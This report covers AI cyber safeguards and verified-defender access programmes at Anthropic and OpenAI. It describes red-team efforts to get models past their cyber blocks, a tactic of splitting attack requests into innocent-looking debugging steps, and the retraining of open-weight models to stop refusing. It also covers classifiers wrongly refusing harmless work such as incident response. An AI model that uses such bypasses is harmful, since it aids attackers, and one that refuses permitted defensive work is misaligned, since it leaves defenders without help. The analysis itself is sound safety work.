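Outside testers found these safeguards hard to get past. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours trying to make Opus 5 carry out a set of harmful cyber tasks and succeeded with one. Another firm, 10a Labs, succeeded with none in about 16 hours, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan failed after 150 attempts at each task. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic hired the testers, and a determined criminal group could spend far longer. Someone could also make requests that each look like ordinary debugging, because repairing a flaw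 and exploiting it begin with the same steps.

The boundary for finding flaws also moves as other models improve. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding a flaw only if other widely available models would miss it. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A safeguard bypass that let a model find it in December 2021, before anyone else could, would have been serious, but the same bypass would not matter today because every scanner detects the flaw.

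### Access for verified defenders

Developers also make exceptions for particular users. Anthropic introduced its first automatic cyber blocks with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes the Cyber Verification Program, which began at the same time and let security professionals apply to have some of the blocks lifted. That month, Anthropic also started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations responsible for critical software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

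Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers on 6 October 2026 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August.

| Tier | Who can join | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Malware analysis, incident investigation, checking whether flaws are real |
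| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government, including existing Glasswing members | Tests of high-risk systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General models with OpenAI's outer layer of cyber blocks removed |
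| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Vetted users doing more advanced research | Models trained specifically for security work, including exploit development |

Anthropic tested its access tiers by giving Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multi-stage attacks from CyScenarioBench. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards for ordinary users stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards interrupted 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none and the model completed 34, about the same success rate as with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

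The same model was therefore either useless for these attacks or fully capable of them, depending on the account. This makes vetting applicants very important, and Anthropic's test did not cover that vetting. Someone who steals a red team's login details, or works for the team and abuses its access, starts with everything the tier allows. Anthropic records what members do so it can look for misuse, and it still immediately blocks Red Team members from actions such as deploying ransomware.

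OpenAI followed the same logic in August. It delayed GPT-6 Astra on a Friday because of the model's hacking ability. The following Monday, it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer risky requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out. Only vetted users could access GPT-5.6-Cyber, so the two decisions are easier to reconcile if the danger depends on who uses a model and not only on the model itself.

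When OpenAI prepared to release Astra in September, it planned to open the model's most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue later. It also trained the public model to refuse more requests. In one evaluation, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, according to Fortune (2026).

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training in vulnerability research. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that it went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow over the next few weeks. OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what each user has permission to do, and by default it accepts automated requests only from approved networks. OpenAI keeps its specialist models in the narrower tier, whereas Anthropic offers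 its most capable models in all three tiers and varies what it blocks in each. OpenAI therefore comes closer to treating specialist training as a hazard in itself.

### What the restrictions cost defenders

The most precise figures on how often classifiers interrupt these models come from FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult computing tasks that emphasizes science and engineering and has little to do with security. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on it, classifiers flagged 42% of calls (individual requests to the model), spread over 26% of attempts. For Opus 5, they flagged 5% of calls, spread over 4% of attempts. Opus 4.8 took over the flagged calls for both models.

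A rough calculation shows what this may have cost. Fable 5 scored 33.7% on the benchmark and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7%. Suppose that the interrupted attempts did only as well as Opus 4.8 does on average, and let s be Fable 5's score on the rest:

0.74 × s + 0.26 × 18.7% = 33.7%, so s ≈ 39%

On that assumption, the interruptions lowered Fable 5's score by about five points. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the interrupted tasks may have been unusually hard or easy.

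The 42% may include interruptions by biology safeguards, so it is not a reliable measure of how often cyber safeguards block harmless programming. Anthropic does not report which classifiers fired, the benchmark includes computational biology, and Anthropic has acknowledged that Fable 5's biology safeguards also produced many false positives. The comparison between the two models is more informative. The share of attempts with an interruption fell by 85%, which matches the roughly 85% reduction Anthropic expected in ordinary use.

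Security work is more likely than most programming to set off these classifiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face has also said that AI models refused its requests for help while it was responding to an incident. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, so such a refusal would be an error by its own standard. One account isn't enough to establish how often this happens, but a false alarm does a defender much more harm during an attack than during routine testing.

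Verification only partly solves the problem. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, but a review for Red Team Access may take weeks, which is too long for a team that applies after an attack has begun. Researchers who work alone can't join the Red Team tier. Even inside Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol can refuse some requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.

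Safeguards also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic's programme generally requires Anthropic to keep customers' data so that it can look for misuse, which some companies won't accept. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that in November the company began a public beta of a system that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

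### The developers' reply

Anthropic set its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign, an approach it calls a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added to end the dispute over export controls interrupts routine coding and debugging even more often. Anthropic accepted that harmless work would be blocked so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

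The reasoning is easier to assess as a calculation. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, H the harm from answering a malicious one, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If answering a malicious request does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one, a developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. Nearly all the people it blocks will then be innocent. If a refusal during an attack does a defender 100 times the usual harm, the threshold rises to about 9%, so a classifier with one fixed setting will be too strict in that case. Vetting helps by lowering the estimated chance that a request is malicious, since a request for an exploit is less suspicious from a known security team than from a stranger.

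These numbers are illustrative, and the dispute is largely about H. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking a request prevents little harm, which weakens the case for a wide margin.

Defenders can also benefit without using the model directly. Since August, Anthropic has let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a security product that returns a list of flaws and suggested patches but doesn't let users instruct the model to write an exploit. A patch can still reveal a flaw to an attacker, but these patches are for the customer's own code.

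Anthropic also points to Glasswing's results. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and the company expects the true number to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The count comes from the partners' own reports, and the flaws remain a risk until someone fixes them. Two days after expanding the programme, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

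### Models that anyone can download

All of these controls depend on the developer running the model. Users send requests to the developer's computers, where classifiers can inspect them and staff can check accounts and look for misuse in the logs. If someone finds a way round the safeguards, the developer can change them for every user at once, as Anthropic did in June.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them to a private computer and run the model without a classifier, an account or a log. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can retrain it to comply. The developer can't recall or update the copies. Leaving out dangerous knowledge before release is one of the few safeguards that remain when the weights are copied, but nobody has shown that it works for cyber capability.

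Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The size of that disadvantage depends on the task. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produce the same exploit demonstration. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so blocking that work on Fable 5 inconvenienced defenders and did little to stop attackers. Blocking makes more sense for exploits that only the strongest closed models can build.

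Access controls on those models therefore give defenders time, much as a disclosure deadline does, until an open model reaches the same level. Some observers expect that to take about a year. Defenders benefit only if they fix flaws before then, and systems that can't install patches quickly, such as industrial controllers, will still be exposed.
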